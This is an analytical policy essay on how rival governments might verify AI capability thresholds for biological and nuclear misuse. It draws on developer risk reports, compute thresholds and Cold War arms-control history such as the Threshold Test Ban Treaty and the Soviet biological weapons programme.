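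Other companies reasoned in the same way. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026* with more than 100 other experts to review the published science for governments. According to AAP's summary, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's finding on biology was that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices. The report also describes the evidence of uplift in practice as mixed. Because the companies acted under uncertainty, their precautions do not prove that the models were dangerous.

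By September 2026 Anthropic was taking this precaution routinely. It said it was difficult to be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 had reached the lower threshold, but that the model was generally more capable than earlier ones it had "conservatively treated" as having done so. Three weeks later it treated Claude Opus 5.5 the same way, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). This avoids a lot of argument, because proving that the next model needs the safeguards adds little once a developer has put them in place.

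The higher threshold is harder to judge. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached it, because the model had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that took considerable expertise to catch. It judged Opus 5.5 to be below the threshold too, because that model shared several of these weaknesses. Doubt did not lead to the same result as it had for the lower threshold, since in June the company had kept Mythos 5 below the higher one despite being uncertain. It still restricted access to dual-use biology research on these models, so some of the precautions applied regardless of the verdict.

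Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again judged that it had not reached the higher threshold. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In a planning exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

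Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but objects that Anthropic has not explained what higher number would have changed it. He writes of a coming step change, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." He worries that each model will look only modestly better than the last until someone finds a way around the weaknesses that kept the models below the threshold. The verdicts on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 both rest largely on such weaknesses. If a user could make up for them by combining the model with other tools or one good specialist, the danger might rise sharply without any jump in the scores.

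He had also complained in August, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that Anthropic had narrowed the higher threshold by rewording it. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests on an earlier model, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on the model's overall risk.

An overall assessment may well be the better way for a company to judge risk, but two rival governments would find such assessments much harder to compare, because each developer could weigh the same weaknesses in a model differently. The governments could ask developers to state before testing which results would count as crossing the threshold and which weaknesses they regard as decisive. If the next model no longer had those weaknesses, the developer would have to either give new public reasons why it had not reached the threshold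 or accept that it had.

### Nuclear weapons and secret evidence

A biologist outside government can usually tell whether a model's answer to a biology question is right. But much of the knowledge behind nuclear weapons is classified. An AI company's staff may not know which of their model's answers about these weapons are correct, or which would matter to someone building a bomb, so they need a government laboratory to judge the answers.

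In the United States this work falls to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. It began assessing Anthropic's models in April 2024. The NNSA has expertise that no private company could plausibly claim to match, and one of its officials, Wendin Smith, described that expertise as "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation" (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

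NNSA staff spent a year probing the Claude models in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about weapons rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones, and announced it on 21 August 2025 (Semafor, *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool*, 2025).

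Anthropic could not show the NNSA its users' private conversations, and the NNSA could not share its secrets, so they tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the NNSA checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use it did flag some harmless conversations, including discussions of events in the Middle East, which Anthropic cleared by looking at them in context. As in the biology trials, invented cases were a useful but imperfect substitute for real ones.

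These figures measure how well the company can spot dangerous conversations, not how much the models could help someone build a bomb. Anthropic's account gives no verdict on how much they could help, and it would be hard to publish a verdict with reasons. If the NNSA explained that an answer was dangerous because a particular detail was right, it would confirm that detail to everyone. The public can therefore learn whether a government thinks a model has crossed a nuclear threshold, but probably not the reasons.

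This is a serious limitation between rivals. An agency can turn secret knowledge into something less sensitive and share it with a company in its own country, as the list of warning signs shows. It would be much more reluctant to share the list with Beijing, because even the choice of warning signs hints at what its scientists consider important. Each government could publish its verdict, which version of the model it tested and how long its staff spent, but the other government would still have to take the judgement on trust.

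### The developer, a government institute or a joint panel

The developer knows its model best. It can test versions without safeguards, repeat a test overnight and find out why a score changed. Outsiders usually get the version with safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model, but the public can use only Fable, and organisations must apply for Mythos. However, the developer also wants to sell the model. If it writes the threshold, chooses the tests and interprets the results, its verdict will convince few people in a rival country, even when it is right.

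Outside review helps if the reviewers see enough of the evidence. In a review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that the verdict depended heavily on exercises run with people, which reviewers who rely on public evidence cannot repeat. METR, a group that tests AI models, had better access when it reviewed an Anthropic report from February 2026. METR reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it saw five passages the company had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That review concerned AI that automates research, but a reviewer of biological risks could be given the same access.

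Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its mission, can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. It had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and an unused right to audit will not reassure a suspicious government.

A government institute has no product to sell. It can also consult people with access to secret information, which makes it the only realistic judge of the nuclear threshold. It can ask several companies for the same evidence and apply one standard to all of them. But unless the law gives it more power, it depends on what the companies show it. It may also come under pressure to clear its own country's leading model, particularly if a foreign competitor is ahead. Neither the United States nor China would have much reason to believe the other's institute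 if it found all of that country's models just below the threshold.

A joint international panel would have the best chance of convincing both sides. The nearest existing example is the panel that advises the International AI Safety Report. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member, and the independent experts who wrote the report had full control over its contents. But those experts reviewed evidence that others had produced, and did not decide whether a named model had crossed a named threshold. A panel making that decision would need access to models and test results that companies guard closely and governments may regard as strategic assets.

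The panel would also have to work much faster. Anthropic alone published verdicts on at least four new models between June and November 2026. A panel that met twice a year would mostly be judging models that people had been using for months.

For biology, the developer could run the tests and hand over all the results, and an institute in its own country could decide whether the model had reached the threshold. A joint panel would set the method and the burden of proof in advance, then examine a sample of past decisions to see whether the American and Chinese institutes had applied both in the same way. The panel could start by giving the two institutes the same open-weight model to judge separately. If they disagreed, it could find out why without asking either country to reveal an unreleased model.

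For nuclear weapons, the panel could compare only the procedures, because neither country's weapons laboratories would show it their evidence.

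## What cannot be monitored, and what might be checked instead

A joint panel can examine only the models and test results that each country gives it. If an American or Chinese developer secretly kept a stronger model in-house, the panel would have no reason to ask about it. Inspectors could in principle search for such models, as the IAEA searches for undeclared nuclear material. Whether governments would let them in depends partly on the technology being inspected, and AI has about the worst combination of features for getting inspectors that access.

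### Why some technologies are harder to limit

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain the difficulty in terms of two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

Distinguishability determines how closely a rival has to look. Spies can count battleships from a distance because heavy guns and armour set them apart from civilian ships. If the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, a state can cheat without hiding anything, and its rival will probably want to send inspectors. Integration determines what else those inspectors would learn. A visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about the host's tanks or aircraft, but a visit to a drone factory might reveal a lot about many other weapons and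 products.

| | Few uses | Uses throughout the armed forces or economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Agreement is easiest. Example: long-range missiles since about 1970. | Agreement is possible if states watch from a distance or restrict inspections. Example: warships. |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Agreement is possible with intrusive inspections. Example: production of nuclear fuel. | Agreement is hardest. Examples: biotechnology and cyber weapons. |

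Vaynman and Volpe compared this theory with the record of 24 military technologies. Missiles show how a change in the technology can make agreement easier. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for space flights and nuclear missiles. The United States therefore wanted inspectors at both military and civilian sites before it would freeze missile numbers, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos and the space rockets had become much larger, so the United States stopped asking for inspections and the two sides agreed on limits.

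Medicine and industry, by contrast, have found more uses for biotechnology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same equipment may be used to make beer, vaccines or biological agents. States agreed to ban biological weapons, but without any verification. Vaynman and Volpe count this as support for their theory, which is a little generous, since a treaty that most countries have joined is not obviously a failure. Daley notes that disputes over export controls and commercial secrets also contributed to the failure of later talks on verifying the ban.

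According to Shaw and colleagues, AI has both of the properties that make monitoring difficult "in spades". The same model can help to design a vaccine or a weapon, and an inspector could not tell from the model file which its owner intended. Access to the file could also expose commercial secrets and how other military systems work. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to fail, even after governments understand the technology better. They suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities, though states could then respond to a violation only after it had happened.

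A threshold for misuse by people outside government can partly follow this advice. The threshold describes a capability, but the duty attached to it concerns behaviour, such as withholding a model or adding safeguards. Foreign testers can check the safeguards on any model that is on sale.

Agreement doesn't depend only on technology. According to New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman's 2026 book on arms control argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can also make agreement possible.

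### When proof costs more than the agreement

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, built a mathematical model of two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other tries to find out. In their model, an agreement requires monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating (the transparency requirement) but does not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

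Suppose a state would gain 5 points from cheating, after subtracting the cost of the weapons, but would lose the 10 points it gains from the agreement if it were caught. It will comply only if the chance of getting caught is at least 50%. If its rival's satellites and spies already provide that chance, the two can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, the state has to let inspectors in for a deal to work.

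Suppose that any inspections good enough to raise the chance above 30% would reveal the state's military weaknesses, and that its rival would then gain more by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The state will refuse anything above 30% and the rival will refuse anything below 50%, so they will not reach a deal even though both would benefit from one. If inspections were safe up to 70%, any level between 50% and 70% would be acceptable to both.

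In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspections never exposed other secrets, the two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state could let inspectors see everything. They conclude that distrust alone does not explain why arms control is rare.

Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it hoped to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. In 2002, American intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The United States invaded the following year. A developer or government that refuses access to its models may likewise have a reason other than hiding a violation.

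The dilemma is worse for AI in one respect, because an inspector cannot take a missile away, but someone with enough access to a frontier model could copy all of it. Coe and Vaynman also assume that a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access. This may not be true of a model's abilities, since a low score may only reflect poor testing.

A misuse threshold does not limit governments' own weapons, so they have less reason to cheat, and weaker monitoring may be enough. Most of the remaining incentive to cheat is commercial, because a company that skips the required safeguards can release its model sooner.

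### What a state's use of AI says about its intentions

Even perfect monitoring of how a state uses AI would not reveal its purpose. Nathan Paxton, who works on biological policy, argues this in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (24 September 2026), writing that biological tools are so thoroughly dual-use that using one "tells almost nothing about the user's intent". A government laboratory that asks a model about a dangerous disease may be working on a vaccine, a weapon, or a defence against somebody else's weapon.

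Paxton discusses a report from earlier that month in which Anthropic, for the first time, documented misuse of its models that could support the development of biological weapons. The company judged users' intentions from technical signs and social ones, such as their country, the credibility of their institution and whether they had hidden their identity. In one case its safeguards did not block the user, partly because the research was dual-use.

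Social signs may help a company notice a lone extremist, but they are much less useful for judging a state, which can run a weapons programme inside a respectable institution with experienced staff. A user's country is also awkward evidence to present to a rival government. If an American company treats a user as more suspicious because he is in China, Beijing is unlikely to accept the result as neutral.

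According to Paxton, a state's intentions also depend on its wider strategy, which may involve security, prestige or the survival of its regime, and they change when its goals change. He adds that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable, so a state may not want them at all. Because intentions can change, an intelligence agency that judged a rival's intentions correctly this year could be wrong about them two years later, even if it missed nothing in the laboratory.

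The rival is also guessing. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on their interpretation of ambiguous signals than on objective facts, usually assume the worst, and let suspicion in one area spread to others. This feeds the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another and push both into an arms race. Prominent Americans want to keep China from getting the most advanced AI, and some prominent people put the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% to 25%. A Chinese leader who heard both might see the exclusion as a threat, and might also reconsider whether the United States wants biological weapons.

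Paxton argues from how leaders generally behave and offers no direct evidence that Chinese leaders have reasoned this way. But people drafting a threshold should take the argument seriously, because a well-meant precaution could produce the same effect. If an American company withholds a model from the public because it has crossed a biological threshold, but lets selected American laboratories keep using it, Chinese leaders could think the United States is keeping a dangerous capability for itself. The company would do well to say publicly what kinds of institution still have access and for what purpose.

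### Counting computation

Negotiators cannot know a rival's intentions, and its laboratories are mostly closed, so they need something else to check. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre suggest three ways to verify limits on military AI: intrusive inspections, rules about things outsiders can observe, such as a system's physical size or weight, and restrictions on computing hardware. A language model has no physical size or weight, which explains much of the interest in hardware.

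The main compute thresholds so far differ both in their figures and in what they require:

| Text | Operations used in training | Consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | More than 10²⁶ | Developer reports to the government | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| The same order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ | Developer reports to the government | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
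| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10²⁵ | Regulators presume systemic risk | In force, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Draft agreement on superintelligence (November 2025) | Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Training needs approval and monitoring | Proposal |
| The same draft agreement | More than 10²⁴ | Nobody may carry out the training | Proposal |

The American figures come from the order's text in the Federal Register (2023) and applied only until the Commerce Department set its own. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) confirms that Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A company can contest the EU's presumption by showing that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

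The draft agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from MIRI researchers who want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, so their cautious figures are not estimates of when a model becomes useful to someone who wants a biological weapon.

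Only the American figure of 10²³ singled out biology. It covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, and was a thousandth of the general figure. Its drafters evidently thought the same amount of computation could be more worrying in one field than another. But a chatbot that had learned a lot of biology from ordinary text would have come under the general figure.

Smaller training runs are also harder to detect. The order separately required companies to report computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running continuously at that speed, such a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations but only about 17 minutes to reach 10²³. A cluster far below the reporting threshold could therefore have trained a biological model over the limit, and a monitor watching only large clusters would have missed it.

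Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in somewhere between about seven months and two years. A developer could then train a model with that ability without exceeding a limit that once excluded it, and so without breaking the agreement. The range is too wide for negotiators to simply write a schedule of reductions into the text.

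Not all of a model's ability comes from its original training. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that a model can do more if its operator lets it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times, and limits on training do not count this computation. Developers can also adapt an existing model with much less computation than it took to build. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Hooker, who calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

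For weapons, a more basic problem is that compute figures don't show what a model was trained on. Two developers could use the same amount of computation even if only one of them included hazardous biology in the training material. The figures also don't show what safeguards a model has, or whether a novice could make use of its answers.

Compute is still useful for deciding which models to examine. *Beyond Training* describes an emerging view among researchers that compute thresholds should be kept as a preliminary screen but not relied on alone. An agreement could require developers to test a general model against the capability threshold if its training used more than a certain number of operations. If governments set that number too low, developers would have to do some extra testing but would not lose a product, so governments could be cautious. Specialised biological models would need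 a separate rule.

Even a screening threshold needs revision. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU's 2023 threshold within months and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

### Data centres, reports and spies

A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders have a reasonable chance of noticing it. Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every run above a certain size and let monitors check it. This would give each side some warning before the other finished a powerful model. Scher and colleagues would look for undeclared chips by combining supply-chain records, data on power use, intelligence and whistleblower reports.

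Watching a data centre can show how much computing is done there, but not what it is for. The same cluster may serve a chatbot company in the morning and an intelligence agency in the afternoon. To learn more, monitors would ask for records of how the owner used the chips, but they could also learn from these how fast the country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. Daley describes a vicious circle in which a government that fears spying restricts the data, the gaps create doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access.

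Daley proposes monitoring systems that reveal only whether the inspected country is complying and let that country check what they collected. For example, some chips could use cryptography to confirm how much computation a training run used without disclosing the training method. He admits that nobody knows whether such systems would hold up against a determined government.

Developers' own reports bear much more directly on weapons than satellite images do, because they can describe test results, safeguards and the company's reasoning. But the company chooses what to include, and it may not mention a model it has not released. A foreign institute can check part of such a report by buying access to the public version of the model and repeating the harmless tests. If its results were very different, it would have good reason to doubt the rest of the report. Matching results would be mildly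 reassuring about that model, but not about any others the company has.

Incident reports show what people try to do with models. Besides Anthropic's report, Paxton mentions one from Google about a user who tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. Such reports include only the misuse that a company notices, and they miss most use of open-weight models. A company that reports ten cases may have a worse problem than one that reports none, or it may just be looking harder. An attempt also doesn't prove that the model helped. A sudden rise in attempts after a release would still be a good reason to test the model again, and the US and China could share such warnings in their planned exchanges about serious incidents.

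Of the substitutes, only a joint evaluation of one model can show whether two countries apply the threshold in the same way, but it cannot reveal a model that one side has left out. Daley wants similar joint exercises, in short cycles, to find out what the monitoring systems can detect and what secrets they leak. He also suggests that a trusted panel test the ways opponents say a country could cheat, and publish its conclusions without the methods. Otherwise, an opponent of the agreement could present every hypothetical trick as proof that the agreement cannot be verified.

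National intelligence needs no permission from the other side, so it is the most likely way to discover a secret data centre or an undeclared project. It is better at finding buildings, purchases and people than at measuring what a model can do. It also depends on luck. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States learned about much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only after a family quarrel led Saddam's son-in-law to defect. A government that finds something may be unable to convince others, because showing the evidence would expose its source.

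An agreement on biological misuse by people outside government should rely mainly on developers' reports and outside tests of public models. Compute records and intelligence could suggest where an unreported model might exist. Even together, these sources would not show that a government had no secret model with dangerous biological abilities, so the governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. Moscow and Washington made similar political judgements in 1963 about how many inspections a complete nuclear test ban should allow. Daley recalls that Moscow offered three a year and Washington wanted seven.

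### AI as a monitoring tool

AI may make weapons programmes easier to detect. Vogel reports in *AI and bio threat assessments* that Trump called in 2025 for an AI-enabled system to identify activities that violate the BWC. Shaw and colleagues describe more modest uses. Software could help analysts notice changes in satellite images of sensitive sites, or combine weak signs such as unusual purchases and activity in remotely operated laboratories. Inspectors could also study a digital copy of a facility before visiting, so that they arrive with better questions.

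These uses are most promising for nuclear weapons. The sites that produce nuclear material are few, mostly large and often already known, so software can monitor specific places. In biology it would have to pick out rare dangerous work from an enormous amount of ordinary research. Suppose that suppliers receive a million legitimate orders for biological materials in a year, and ten from people who want a weapon. A system that caught 90% of the dangerous orders and wrongly flagged only 1% of the legitimate ones would flag nine dangerous orders and about 10,000 legitimate ones, mostly from hospitals, universities and companies. People would still have to investigate all of them.

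Shaw and colleagues expect AI to assist human judgement rather than replace it, and the Asilomar Principles would keep people accountable for the conclusions. Shaw and colleagues also warn that AI could speed up the work inspectors are looking for, so a dangerous biological capability might appear before anyone could confidently say a weapons programme existed.

Better analysis can also make governments less willing to share data. Software that can detect an undeclared training run from power records may also reveal a laboratory's schedule or the weak points in a country's computing supply. Daley points out that the inspected country must consider what its rival could infer from stored data, now or with future systems. A government might therefore refuse to share records that would have seemed harmless ten years ago.

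A monitor could not use any of this to determine whether a model had reached a capability threshold, because a satellite image of a data centre does not show how capable the model inside it is at biology. AI monitoring would mainly help later, by giving investigators a better chance of catching someone who had already got help from a model and was trying to build a weapon.

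## Earlier limits agreed before they could be checked

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union accepted two limits that neither could fully check. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons. The Soviet Union seems to have largely kept to the test limit, but it secretly broke the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale.

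### A treaty with a blank for the number

In March 1974 Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed in principle to ban nuclear tests above a size they had yet to choose. Their delegations wrote the treaty in Moscow in five weeks. Timerbaev (2007), writing from the Soviet side in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974*, recalls that the delegations had to agree on a text and leave a space for the size limit. This let the scientists get on with their work. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that experts from either side could go to the blackboard during a formal meeting and argue their case.

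The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had little to do with what anyone could measure. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that the head of the US arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Richard Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised this to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Experts thought that seismic stations outside the testing country could readily monitor any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine think the United States most likely chose 150 because it would hardly disturb the American weapons programme. The limit also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on an Arctic island.

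Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the treaty on 3 July 1974, but the limit did not apply until spring 1976. In the meantime the United States tested new warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed the Soviet Union was doing much the same. This left less to gain from breaking the limit once it applied.

FAS's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reports that neither country ratified the treaty for years, though each announced in 1976 that it would observe the limit. The two sides had agreed to exchange details of the rock at their test sites and the true size of some past explosions, but only after ratification. This information would have made each side's estimates much more accurate. Several American senators hesitated to ratify because the United States could not measure Soviet tests well enough, yet it could not get the data to measure them better until the Senate ratified.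 The exchange took place in June 1988. An AI agreement could avoid this problem by having the two sides exchange test data when they sign.

### Estimating the size of an explosion

Detecting a 150-kiloton test and telling it from an earthquake was easy, according to the conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties*, but estimating its size was "remarkably contentious". Seismologists first measured the waves that reached stations around the world and converted them into an average magnitude. They then worked out the explosion's size, or yield, from a formula based on earlier tests:

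magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction for the test site

A and B are constants. The United States had derived its formula from its own tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, weakens them much less, so the same explosion looks bigger there. American scientists had known about this problem since the 1960s. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

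In 1974 American officials considered their estimates of a nuclear test's yield accurate to within a factor of two. At that accuracy, about 95% of estimates for a test of exactly 150 kilotons would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. More than half would fall between 118 and 190 kilotons, and only one in 40 would be 300 or above.

Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might therefore really be 300. This was possible for a single test, but it did not mean that Moscow could safely test at 300. A 300-kiloton explosion had only about a one in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or less, and the same chance of being estimated at 600 or more. If the errors were independent, two such tests had about a one in 1,600 chance of both appearing legal.

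Smaller violations were harder to detect. On the same assumptions, a 200-kiloton test would produce an estimate above the limit about four times in five, but a legal test at exactly 150 kilotons would do so half the time. A single estimate was therefore not enough to tell the two apart. A long series would be, since 20 tests at 200 kilotons would give about 16 estimates over the limit, while 20 tests at 150 would give about ten.

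This works only if the errors are random. An error in the site correction affects every test at that site in the same direction, so extra tests just make the wrong answer look more certain.

### The accusations of the 1980s

When the limit took effect in 1976, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration complained privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a site correction, but they recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested because they wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests.

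Suppose the Nevada formula overstated Soviet yields by a factor of 2.25, so that a legal 150-kiloton test appeared to be about 338 kilotons. The full correction would bring the estimate back to 150. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, half the correction would divide the estimate by only 1.5, leaving it at 225. A country that tested at the limit without exceeding it would then appear to be cheating nearly every year.

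From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. A statement of 23 January 1984 (Reagan Library, 1984) included the charge in a long list of Soviet breaches of arms agreements. Ronald Reagan repeated it in a December 1985 report, quoted in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. In 1988 the director of the arms control agency said the United States called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. Van der Vink and Paine object that he was practically treating uncertainty as evidence of cheating. They are right, since by his reasoning a country could be judged guilty because its rival had poor instruments.

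Van der Vink and Paine say that even with the best estimate of the site correction, a few Soviet tests seemed to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce. They had a stake in the argument, because van der Vink had directed a study of test monitoring for Congress and Paine worked for an environmental group. But Ifft, who spent his career in government, says that experts eventually accepted the lower British estimates of Soviet yields as more accurate. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody knows whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit, by accident or on purpose.

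Other writers thought the treaty itself was the problem. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that distant seismic stations were not accurate enough for effective verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* presented the treaty as a symbol of the mistake of signing agreements before securing "ironclad verification requirements". The critics' complaint about uncertainty was reasonable, but some of the uncertainty was avoidable. Seismologists could have combined estimates from different types of wave. If each estimate was accurate to a factor of two and the errors were independent, combining two types would have cut the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three to 1.5. They would have needed stations inside the Soviet Union to do this. In 1979 Moscow accepted an American proposal for one such station, but Washington then decided that export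 controls it had introduced after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan prevented it from supplying the equipment.

In talks between 1974 and 1976, the two governments agreed not to treat "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" as a violation, although either side could ask for consultations about them. The Soviet Union had suggested an understanding of this kind because even the people who built a bomb could not predict its yield exactly. The agreed text, which FAS reprints in full, covers mistakes by the country carrying out the test. It does not cover errors in the other country's estimate of the yield, which the two sides argued about for the next decade. An AI agreement would need to allow for both kinds of error, because a developer can misjudge its own model and a foreign institute can test it badly.

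### The joint tests of 1988

Reagan wanted to replace distant seismic measurements with CORRTEX, an American method that required access to the test site. Technicians lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measured how quickly the shock wave crushed it. The method could be accurate, but near the limit, an error of one metre in that distance could change the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

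In the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions. Soviet scientists measured a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Nevada test embarrassed the Americans because CORRTEX measurements put its yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The State Department insisted that the explosion had complied. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations, using the method the Americans had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons.

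The Soviet test gave a more useful result. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom estimated its yield from seismic waves at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements, and concluded that this supported earlier findings that the Soviet Union had complied. Two joint tests could not settle every dispute about past tests, but they let both sides compare the methods on the same explosions. By February 1990 the US government no longer called violations "likely" and said only that past evidence suggested them.

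In June 1990 the American and Soviet governments agreed on a new verification protocol. It allowed seismic monitoring, on-site inspection of tests planned to exceed 35 kilotons, and on-site measurement of those planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The Soviet side monitored two American tests before US testing stopped in 1992. The Americans had no Soviet tests to monitor under the protocol because Mikhail Gorbachev halted testing in 1991.

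### A ban that depends on purpose

The BWC has no equivalent of the 150-kiloton limit because its ban depends on purpose. The ban is not absolute, as ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains, and a laboratory may keep a dangerous organism to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. An inspector might notice a quantity far too large for any vaccine project, but would otherwise have to judge what the scientists intended.

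The nuclear negotiators faced the same difficulty, because the Soviet Union also used nuclear explosions for digging and for putting out oil-well fires. The State Department's *PNE Treaty* acknowledges that the technology for these explosions is essentially the same as that for weapons. In a companion treaty of 1976, the two governments treated any explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful, so nobody had to prove what an explosion was for. No single explosion could exceed 150 kilotons in either place. A capability threshold similarly avoids the question of purpose if it depends on what a model can do rather than on what its owner intends.

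Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site verification and a ban on research. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, says that the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969. The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, a few months before countries began signing the treaty on 10 April 1972.

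The Soviet programme continued after the treaty came into force in March 1975, in violation of its terms. It had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation. Leitenberg's account draws on internal Soviet documents as well as interviews, so the violation is not in serious doubt.

Leitenberg also describes how, after 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that an American biological programme was still running in secret. They ended the deception in mid-1971, before the treaty opened for signature. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the false messages did not influence the Soviet decision. Sending them was still reckless, because a rival that believed them would have had no inspectors to correct it.

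### From denial to admission

In 1980, American intelligence agencies suspected that a 1979 epidemic in the Urals had come from Soviet weapons work. Soviet officials blamed natural causes, and some American allies doubted the accusation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Germ Lab Caused Epidemic in ’79* (1992). A senior Soviet scientist defected in October 1989 and told Britain and the United States much more about the weapons programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, the two governments pressed Soviet leaders as many as 15 times to end it. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it existed.

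In April 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered an end to offensive research, and by mid-June he had publicly admitted that military researchers had caused the epidemic. In September, according to Dybvik's *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (1992), Russian officials confirmed the illegal programme to American and British officials in Moscow. They promised visitors access to whole facilities, with the right to take samples and interview staff.

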